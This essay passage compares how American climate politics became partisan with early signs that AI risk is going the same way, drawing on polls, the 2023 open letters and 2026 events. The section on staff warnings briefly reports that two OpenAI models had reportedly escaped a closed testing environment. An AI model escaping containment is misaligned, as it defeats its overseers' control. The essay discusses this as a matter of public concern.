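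Government pressure is only part of the reason for this caution. Brysse and her colleagues, whose 2013 paper Critch and Krueger cited, called the tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to scientific norms of restraint. Sea level is the standard example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, but it left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because scientists did not understand it well enough to estimate it. Hansen complained about this kind of reticence in a paper that year. The range in the IPCC's next assessment was 26 to 82 centimeters. The panel had followed its own rules in 2007, but a reader who took the first range as the whole danger would have been misled. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the outcomes that worry people most have the least published evidence.

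### Does stating the consensus change minds?

Few voters read IPCC reports, but many have heard that scientists agree. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues call this perception a "gateway belief". In their model, someone who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree becomes more certain that warming is real and human-caused, worries more about it, and so becomes more willing to support action. For their 2015 paper, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, they asked 1,104 Americans to estimate the share of climate scientists who agreed. They then told most of the participants that 97 percent did, using plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, and asked again. The estimates rose by about 13 percentage points.

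The dispute is about the later steps. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs, reanalyzed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He found that people who saw the message were not significantly more supportive of action than people who had not. Van der Linden's group replied that the message affected support indirectly, by changing the other beliefs first, and reported the same chain in a replication with 6,301 Americans. Conservatives, who had started with lower estimates, moved further. But the experimenters could randomly assign only the message, not the beliefs in the middle of the chain, so the evidence for the later links is correlational. Kahan's result therefore matters more to a campaigner, who needs people to support a law and gains little if they only learn the correct percentage.

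Later work supports a modest version of the theory. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate and other contested science and found that a single message raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12. The increase in belief would move an average person to about the 55th percentile of those who never saw the message. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested consensus messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Beliefs and worry again changed slightly, and the messages had no direct effect on support for public action. Telling people that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis had no additional effect.

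These are the effects of one brief message, and repetition might add to them. Participants in most such studies also hear no reply, while people outside the laboratory encounter *manufactured doubt*, the deliberate exaggeration of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The messages didn't drive conservatives away, which is encouraging for anyone worried about polarization. But such messages need a consensus to report, and that is hard to establish on AI.

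### The open letters of 2023

David Krueger, the machine learning professor who wrote with Critch about failures of discussion, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his career human extinction from AI was taboo, and researchers feared losing their jobs if they raised it. Two public statements in 2023 broke the taboo.

The first letter came in March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 1,000 people had signed early on. The total later passed 30,000. Sam Altman did not sign, and he complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023).

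He did sign the second, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published in May. The 22-word statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Krueger says he initiated the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show them how many others shared their concern.

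The Charney report gave a mechanism, an estimate and a margin of error, each of which another scientist could check. The 2023 statement showed what prominent people were willing to sign, which was news, but it contained no argument or probability for a skeptic to examine. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept it short on purpose, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and the signatories disagreed about both the threat and the remedy.

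The statement's brevity led to a misunderstanding with at least one signatory. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI would cause human extinction. He had read the statement as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk to take seriously without panicking, and he resolved to stop signing group statements.

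Other experts rejected it outright. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, respected several of the signatories but titled his reply *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, argued that dealing with the harms AI already causes should come first, and that alarming people with ambiguous projections was a poor way to begin. The linguist Emily Bender suspected the companies of using the threat to distract from their own practices. Charney's group never faced that suspicion because none of its members ran an oil company.

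Climate change is missing from the statement's list of comparable risks, and the drafters do not appear to have explained why. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) counts climate scientists among the signatories and compares AI with nuclear weapons and COVID-19, but gives no reason for leaving climate out. Krueger gave none either when he described the statement to the Canadian committee. Some supporters discussing it online that week guessed that mentioning climate would draw criticism from the left for belittling climate change and from the right for making AI risk look equally political. Others thought that leaving it out would itself look right-wing. These guesses are not evidence of what the drafters intended, but they do show that people in the movement already treated the word "climate" as a partisan signal in 2023.

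### The staff warnings of 2026

By 2026 much of the alarm was coming from inside AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped a closed testing environment. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and his statement spread very widely. According to Fortune, this was at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023, and the response set it apart. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent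 systems.

The July letter improved on the 2023 statement by including a specific request. Its signatories were also arguing against their employers' immediate commercial interest, which makes Bender's suspicion harder to sustain. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" is harder to check than Hansen's 99 percent. Hansen compared a measured trend with a century of temperature records, and other scientists could repeat the calculation. There is no record of past superintelligent systems, so Hubinger's figure is one well-informed man's judgment. It may be right, but another expert can give a different number, and the public has no obvious way to choose between them.

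### Building an IPCC for AI

Thirty countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Bengio led the work, and 96 experts produced the first edition in January 2025. Like the IPCC, they assessed existing research and recommended no policies, but they had full control of the text. Advisers nominated by governments commented on drafts but could not hold up the report over its wording, as government delegates to the IPCC can.

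This made the report much faster. An update followed in October 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026. If an assessment on the IPCC's timetable had started when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it would not be due until late 2027 at the earliest. The drawback is that governments have less ownership of the findings, so a minister who dislikes one can attribute it to Bengio and his colleagues. This may be tolerable, given how easily the Trump administration disowned a climate summary that it had formally approved.

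The United Nations also has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must report every year. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to approve the members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The IPCC's authority depends on the biggest emitters and oil producers taking part when it approves a text. The UN panel began with an open objection from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. However, if American and Chinese delegates had to agree on every line about AI, they might well cut the sentences about racing and military use first.

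### How much researchers agree

Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Cook and colleagues (2013) examined almost 12,000 abstracts of climate papers and found that 97 percent of those stating a position on the cause attributed warming to humans. In 2021, Lynas and colleagues put the figure above 99 percent, and the IPCC called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

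Nothing similar exists for AI risk. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. About 68 percent thought superhuman AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted replied, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

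A smaller survey suggests that part of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the basic argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. More exposure to the arguments might reduce the disagreement, although people who already find a risk implausible have less reason to read about it. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have shifted.

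The comparison with 97 percent is also somewhat unfair to AI, because that figure concerns the cause of past warming, while the chance of extinction is a forecast about machines that don't exist yet. A better comparison would be with how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will bring, a question on which scientists worked with Charney's wide range for forty years.

A panel without a consensus can't give campaigners a figure like climate science's 97 percent, and it shouldn't manufacture one by averaging guesses. If it insists on unanimity, its statements will be too weak to be useful. It can still establish what AI systems do in tests and report the range of opinion on the rest. The first International AI Safety Report did this with loss of control, which it said some experts considered implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but worth attention because of the stakes. It also described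 an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean adopting unnecessary measures and waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Suomi had raised much the same problem with the White House in 1979.

Governments have sometimes acted while scientists were still divided or uncertain. In 1990, two years after Hansen told the Senate that the greenhouse effect had been detected, the IPCC concluded in its first report that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. Governments still adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. It set no binding limits on emissions, but every later climate treaty builds on it.

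## How climate change became a partisan issue

For almost a decade after Hansen's testimony, Americans did not divide by party over global warming. In 1997, 47 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of warming had "already begun to happen". The sociologist Riley Dunlap's *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (2008) put those shares at 41 and 76 percent, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) puts them at 28 and 82 percent. The parties are now even further apart on whether human pollution or natural change does more to warm the planet, a question Gallup has asked since 2001.

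| Gallup question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects have already begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2008 | 73% | 42% | 31 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Up to 2008, most of the gap on the first question came from Democrats, who moved up 30 points while Republicans moved down six. Republicans moved more after that, and people usually describe the whole divide as Republicans turning against the science. Nationally, 44 percent of adults worry a great deal about warming, two points below the record, but only 6 percent of Republicans do, the lowest share Gallup has found. This looks like slow progress for a campaign that needs a national majority, but like failure for one that needs votes from both parties in the Senate.

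The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), 52 percent of Republicans and 94 percent of Democrats say there is solid evidence of rising temperatures. So a fair number of Republicans seem to accept that the planet is warming but not that the effects have begun. Questions about policy divide people more. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans want the federal government to do more, and that this gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade the Pew Research Center has asked the question. Some of the growth in the partisan gap may also come from people changing parties. If a Republican who worries about the climate becomes an independent, the gap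 widens even though nobody's views on climate have changed.

Politicians divided before voters did. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, has scored members of Congress since 1970 on how often they vote its way. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, chart the scores by chamber and party. The party averages already differed in the 1970s and moved apart quickly in the 1990s, when voters still agreed about warming. By 2018 the parties' scores hardly overlapped. Mother Jones' *Congress Just Got a Whole Lot of F's on Their Environmental Report* (2018) counted more than 100 Democrats with perfect scores and 170 lawmakers with zero. Republicans in the House's bipartisan climate caucus averaged 16 percent, more than three times their party's average, according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*.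 Cama (2026), in *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard*, reports that 118 Democrats received perfect scores for their votes in 2025.

These scores are better evidence of when the parties separated than of how far apart they moved. The League of Conservation Voters leaves out nearly all votes on which everyone agrees, according to its *2025 Scorecard Report*. The 2025 list of votes also covered voting rights and presidential nominees, and counted the Republican budget law twice. A low score therefore partly measures loyalty to the Republican Party on other subjects.

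### From Kyoto to the 2010 elections

Republicans and Democrats voted together in the first major Senate vote on a climate treaty. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries from emissions limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

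In the fall of 1997, President Clinton tried to win the public over to his administration's view of global warming, with a White House conference and heavy press coverage. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans before and after this effort for *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion* (2000). Average opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved toward the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it. The surveys were only a few months apart, so gradual changes in who belonged to each party can't explain much of this divergence.

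Democrats and Republicans were already divided over climate change when Al Gore, Clinton's vice president and the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, released the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. Gallup had found a 20-point gap between the parties over the cause of warming in 2001. Gore became the country's best-known climate advocate, and people often blame him for the split. His film may have widened it. The share of Republicans who blamed human activity for warming fell from 52 percent in 2003 to 42 percent in 2008.

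In 2008 the parties might still have converged on climate policy. The Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, and his opponent, Barack Obama, both wanted to limit emissions. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared in a television advertisement with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, to call for action on climate. But only seven Republican senators voted that June to advance a bill to cap emissions, so The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016) goes too far in stating that most Republican politicians then supported climate policy.

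Before the election, Dunlap and his colleague Aaron McCright suspected that a McCain victory offered the best chance of persuading skeptics, according to Science News' *(Political) party animals*. If Obama won and used the science to justify costly policies, they thought, Republicans might "dig in their heels". Obama won, and in June 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. The cap-and-trade bill would have set a falling limit on national emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, but it never came to a vote in the Senate.

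Public belief in global warming fell during the same period. Common Dreams' *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009) describes Pew polls in which the share of Americans who thought the planet was warming dropped from 71 percent in April 2008 to 56 percent in October 2009. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who thought the effects had begun fell to 29 percent by 2010. The share of Democrats also fell, from 76 to 70 percent, though they had no partisan reason to become more skeptical. The recession probably caused part of the decline by making people worry more about jobs.

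Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican congressman from South Carolina who accepted climate science and proposed taxing carbon, lost his primary by a wide margin in the summer of 2010. Other Republicans took his defeat as a warning, although he had angered his voters on several issues. Republicans gained 63 House seats that November. Gingrich later called the advertisement with Pelosi one of the dumbest things he had done in recent years.

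### What moved the voters

In 2009 voters were hearing from a Democratic president, living through a recession and seeing advertisements paid for by the industries the climate bill threatened. These influences coincided, so their effects can't be separated by timing alone.

Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2013. They considered five possible influences: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, and campaigning by advocates and their opponents. They used structural equation modeling, which estimates the strength of each link in a diagram of possible influences. Elite cues, campaigning by advocates, weather and the economy all affected concern. Media coverage did too, but it largely followed politicians' statements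 and the economy. Giving the public more scientific information had no effect.

This method depends on the researchers correctly identifying which factor causes which. Politicians may speak about climate because voters already worry about it. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that lawmakers' attention to climate responds to news stories and outside events. Carmichael and Brulle's sample was also small, at about fifty quarters, and they called their conclusions tentative. They explained the average level of concern, which can stay the same while the parties move apart, as it did in 1997.

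In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula used nearly 200 polls to track Republicans' skepticism about climate change between 1986 and 2014, and software to measure what the news contained. Skepticism followed cues from party politicians, above all from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula attribute this to backlash, in which people who distrust a politician turn against what that politician supports. According to the Breakthrough Institute essay on the subject, even mainstream conservative outlets had a mixed record on climate denial, and the messages Republicans encountered were overwhelmingly climate warnings from politicians they opposed.

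Democrats tend to talk about climate when they are proposing climate laws, so Republicans may have been reacting to the laws, or to advertising against them. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test how party cues affected their views. They chose who saw which cue, which avoided the timing problem, and the results supported the backlash account. But they recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, whose users don't represent all voters. An experiment of this kind also can't show the effect of twenty years of such cues.

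Michael Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical about climate change, but no more skeptical about evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. If following the news were simply a sign of being a more committed conservative, it should have predicted doubt about both. In the 1990s, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming, because they had not yet learned from the news that it was a partisan issue.

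Tesler's survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less skeptical if more Republican members of Congress accepted climate science. This finding emphasizes signals from a voter's own party, while Merkley and Stecula emphasize backlash against the other party. Both accounts could be true, but they have different implications for campaigners. If backlash matters most, prominent Democrats should say less. If voters mainly follow their own leaders, campaigners should focus on recruiting Republicans, and Democratic silence would achieve little.

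Knowing more science doesn't stop people's values from shaping their views on climate change. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested 1,540 Americans on basic science and mathematics, measured their values, and asked them to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. "Egalitarian communitarians", who distrust commerce and favor collective action, gave an average rating of 7.4. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect authority and dislike interference with business, gave an average of 3.15. The gap between the two groups was widest among the people who scored best on science and mathematics.

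Kahan and his colleagues attribute this to the motivated reasoning that Herd also blamed, and they think it is rational for each individual. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose friends, but his opinion has no effect on the climate. People who are good at handling evidence are also good at finding reasons to agree with their friends. The correlations were small, though (0.08 in one group and −0.12 in the other), and the study was a single survey, so it can't show that learning science makes anyone more partisan.

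The studies are good evidence that voters divided because politicians did. They are much weaker evidence that publicity alone was enough to divide voters. Climate warnings were in the news from 1988, but Gallup's question showed no party gap in 1997, and attentive conservatives were if anything more willing to believe the scientists. The rival-party model from the 2020 LessWrong thread probably describes part of what happened. But none of these studies explains why the politicians divided. Their ideology, their states' economies and industry lobbying are all plausible reasons.

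### Vaccines and nanotechnology

If partisan cues matter this much, the way an issue first reaches the public might decide which side it belongs to. Kahan's best evidence for this comes from the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which is sexually transmitted and causes cervical cancer. American health officials recommended the vaccine for adolescent girls. Kahan writes in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that political disputes then kept every state but one from requiring it.

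Like the HPV vaccine, the hepatitis B vaccine protects against a sexually transmitted virus, but states added it to their required childhood vaccines with little trouble. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, attribute the difference to how each was introduced. Health agencies normally handle new vaccines through routine administrative decisions, and parents hear about them from a doctor. Merck's decisions sent its HPV vaccine through state legislatures instead. As a result, according to *Key Insight*, from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, most people first learned of the vaccine from partisan news about whether to make it compulsory for schoolgirls, with opposing experts who clearly belonged to opposing camps.

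In an earlier experiment, the same group invented experts and gave them photographs and book titles that suggested particular values. Kahan (2010) reports in *Fixing the Communications Failures* that participants became more polarized when the expert who looked conservative attacked the vaccine and the one who looked egalitarian defended it. When the researchers swapped the arguments, people shifted their positions and the polarization disappeared.

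This is evidence for choosing messengers carefully and for making technical decisions through agencies where possible. It is weaker evidence that Merck caused the dispute, because the two vaccines differed in other ways. Doctors usually give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, and a vaccine for twelve-year-old girls raises the subject of sex more directly. The dispute also did not always follow party lines. In 2007, Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered the HPV vaccine for schoolgirls, and the Republican legislature overruled him.

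A more discouraging study, Kahan and four colleagues' *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), examined opinions of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Most Americans knew almost nothing about it. Participants who received no information held similar views of it even when their values differed. Those who read a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits divided along the same lines as over climate change and nuclear power. They apparently judged the technology by what they already believed about industry and risk, without any politician or company telling them what to think.

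A careful, neutral introduction may not be enough to keep a subject out of politics. But nanotechnology never became a major partisan issue outside the laboratory, probably because politicians had little reason to fight over it. People may be ready to divide over a new technology for years before somebody proposes a rule with large costs and they actually do. The HPV experiment also suggests that swapping the messengers can reverse the division early on, although it does not show whether this would still work after two decades of party conflict.

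Kahan (2013) asked what might have happened if scientists had understood all this when James Hansen gave his first warnings. No one can test this directly, but other countries received the same scientific warnings under different political conditions.

### Britain and other countries

Hornsey, Harris and Fielding compared 25 countries in *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations* (2018). The link between conservatism and climate skepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in any other country, and it was weak in most of the others. Conservative beliefs therefore don't lead people to reject climate science unless something in a country's politics connects the two. The link also tended to be stronger in countries with high emissions per person, which would make sense if industries with more to lose fight harder.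 A comparison of 25 countries can't prove this, because heavy emitters differ from other countries in many ways. Tesler similarly found, using different data, that the United States was the only country where interest in politics went with both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, was one of the first prominent politicians in Britain to warn about climate change, in a speech to the Royal Society in 1988. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth began a public campaign for a law to cut emissions. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that year and wanted to modernize his party, supported it. The Labour government introduced a bill, and in October 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. The act required Britain to cut its emissions by 80 percent from their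 1990 level by 2050, and set up an independent committee to recommend five-year limits along the way. A Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019.

The agreement between the parties has since weakened. In 2023 another Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars by five years. In March 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, called net zero by 2050 impossible, and that October she promised to repeal the act. Her party was by then losing right-wing voters to Reform UK, which opposes net zero.

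Britain had no comparable party split for about fifteen years, despite a loud public campaign. Its coal industry had already shrunk, so the law had fewer powerful opponents than it would have had in America. Still, British campaigners publicized the issue without tying it to one party, which is a counterexample to the strong form of the climate warning. The parties' agreement also lasted long enough to matter. When Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, its emissions were about half their 1990 level.

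### Did polarization block climate policy?

Strategists who cite climate as a warning usually assume that the party split prevented action. In an online discussion about organizing for AI safety, one commenter complained that people keep making this argument without checking it. The commenter wrote that climate is a bipartisan issue in most countries, that other obstacles to climate policy have been much greater, and that it seemed odd to judge an international problem entirely by US politics. Another participant replied that in the United States, the dispute over whether warming is real had displaced discussion of what to do about it.

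American climate policy had serious problems before the parties' voters split. In 1993 Clinton proposed a broad tax on energy, which failed although Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, because Democratic senators from energy-producing states opposed it. The Senate later rejected Kyoto's terms unanimously. Cutting emissions imposes costs now, and in certain places, for benefits that come later and go to everyone, so climate policy is difficult to pass in any party system.

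Party conflict contributed to the failure of the Senate climate bill in 2009 and 2010. Democrats held 59 or 60 of the Senate's 100 seats for most of that period and needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to prevent a final vote. Several Democrats from coal and industrial states were unwilling to support the bill, so it needed Republican votes. Lindsey Graham, the one Republican senator who had helped write a compromise, withdrew in the spring of 2010. A few more Republican votes might have saved the bill. The recession and the long fight over health care also hurt its chances.

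The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that environmental groups had relied on a behind-the-scenes bargain with large companies and had too little organized support among voters. Meanwhile, conservative activists were putting heavy pressure on Republican politicians. If she is right, the cap-and-trade bill failed in 2010 partly because its supporters worked too quietly. Other scholars put more weight on the economy and the Senate's rules, so her account isn't settled, but anyone who cites the bill's failure as an argument against public campaigning has to address it.

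In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Without Republican support, they had to avoid the filibuster by using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxes and spending. The act could therefore subsidize clean energy generously, but it could not include the national limit on emissions that Waxman-Markey would have set.

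It also made the law easy to attack. In July 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that the League of Conservation Voters said "gutted" the act's climate provisions. The League is partisan, and Congress kept much of the support for nuclear power and energy storage, but it ended the main subsidies for wind and solar power years early. Many of the factories the act had paid for were in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had written to their Speaker in 2024 asking him not to repeal all of its tax credits. Almost all of those still in Congress voted for the 2025 law anyway. Trump also withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement for the second time. Insurance Journal describes the quick reversal of policies to cut emissions, both Biden's and older ones.

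Laws passed with bipartisan support have lasted longer. The Senate approved the Clean Air Act of 1970 without opposition, and large majorities of both parties strengthened it in 1990. It still governs American air pollution. Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, recalls that Richard Nixon, a Republican president, worked with a Democratic Congress on several of the main environmental laws of the period. Those laws dealt with smog and dirty rivers, which voters could see, so bipartisan support isn't the only reason they survived. Still, a major law losing most of its force within three years fits the account in *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, in which reversals follow sudden policy changes. The record between 2010 and 2022 looked more like deadlock.

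Much of the progress outside Congress did not depend on American party politics. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, mainly because Germany and other countries paid for early installations and Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production. The European Union has capped emissions from its power stations and heavy industry since 2005. American emissions fell over this period, largely because cheap natural gas replaced coal. Texas, which Republicans have governed for decades, became the country's leading producer of wind power.

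Solar power became cheap because several governments subsidized it, and worldwide emissions were still close to their highest level ever in 2024. These facts don't support the view of another participant in the online discussion, who took falling costs to mean that climate had turned out to be an easy problem, solvable without much help from governments. But the same participant made a better point about AI. People bought solar power once it was cheap, whatever they thought of climate science. If making AI safe never becomes cheap enough for companies to do it willingly, it will depend more on laws, and a party split that makes laws narrow and easy to repeal would do more damage to AI safety than it did to climate policy.

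## Whether AI risk is dividing the public by party

Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers when pollsters first asked Americans about AI risk. In July 2023, the survey company YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that three in four voters in each party thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. Of all the voters polled, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up.

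The institute ran another poll in June 2024, when technology companies were warning that regulation would hand the lead to China. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing to build extremely powerful AI. The wording may have contributed to the match, because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which would probably appeal to Republicans in particular. In the same poll, 73 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

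Fox News gave 1,001 voters a similar choice in December 2025. Eight in ten favored careful development over rushing to stay ahead of other countries, though Democrats were more likely to say so than Republicans. The share who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points in two years, to 63 percent. It rose 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so the increase among Republicans must have been much smaller.

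The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and still described AI as "not a polarized issue". But the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. That difference could matter later, because much of what the public hears about AI risk comes from researchers.

The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, polled voters three times in 2025 on a ban on state AI laws and reports overwhelming opposition in both parties. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban, originally meant to last ten years, from a budget bill, but senators agreed less than the vote suggests. They had been negotiating a compromise until shortly before the vote, and once it collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it. Senators also objected for many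 reasons, including child safety and the rights of states, so few were voting on whether AI might escape human control.

This early agreement is only weak evidence against the prediction that AI will divide the public by party as climate did, because Democrats and Republicans also largely agreed about climate at first. A better test is whether the partisan gap on AI later widened.

### Voters trade places

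The first sign of a party gap came around the 2024 presidential election. *Support for AI Development*, a 2024 paper on a daily opinion survey, found that Republican support for developing AI had risen and overtaken Democratic support. Its explanations are speculative. Republicans might have liked AI's growing commercial use, Democrats might have disliked Elon Musk's association with it, or people might expect more good from a new technology when their own party is about to govern. The paper warns that AI "may face a future resembling the politicization of climate science".

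Other researchers later found the same reversal. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans were, while overall confidence had hardly changed. Opinions of AI companies moved in the same direction. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed these companies about equally in 2024, according to the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations. Two years later, Democrats' views had become much less favorable and Republicans' views more favorable.

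The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, and more than a year later the parties still agreed that AI needed a careful approach. They began to switch positions when the presidency was changing hands. This timing fits better with the view that voters follow politicians than with the view that warnings alone polarize the public.

If voters were mainly reacting to who held the White House, the two parties' positions could reverse again under a Democratic president. Climate opinions didn't reverse that way. Most Republicans doubted that warming had begun, whether Bush, Obama or Trump was president. Trust in AI companies also differs from belief in AI risk, since someone can distrust OpenAI without thinking its models will kill anyone. In the Rutgers survey, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans still wanted strict regulation of AI.

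### The "hoax" posts of September 2026

The Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation had already put AI risk in the news when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, with Sam Altman's support.

Trump responded the next day, during a visit to Ireland, by saying that people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force. He went further on September 14 in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

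That question reflects a suspicion about the companies' motives that is shared by people outside Trump's party, including Emily Bender. But in the post that likened the "AI Hoax" to the "Global Warming Scam", he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats", although the warnings he was answering came mainly from company heads and their employees. More than his other posts that week, this one presented concern about AI as a Democratic position. It also gave Republicans who already rejected climate warnings a familiar reason to reject warnings about AI.

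Other prominent Republicans adopted the message within days, according to an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, repeated the word "hoax" and described an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said Americans "shouldn't be scared of anything". House Speaker Mike Johnson made clear that he didn't want Congress to take up the issue.

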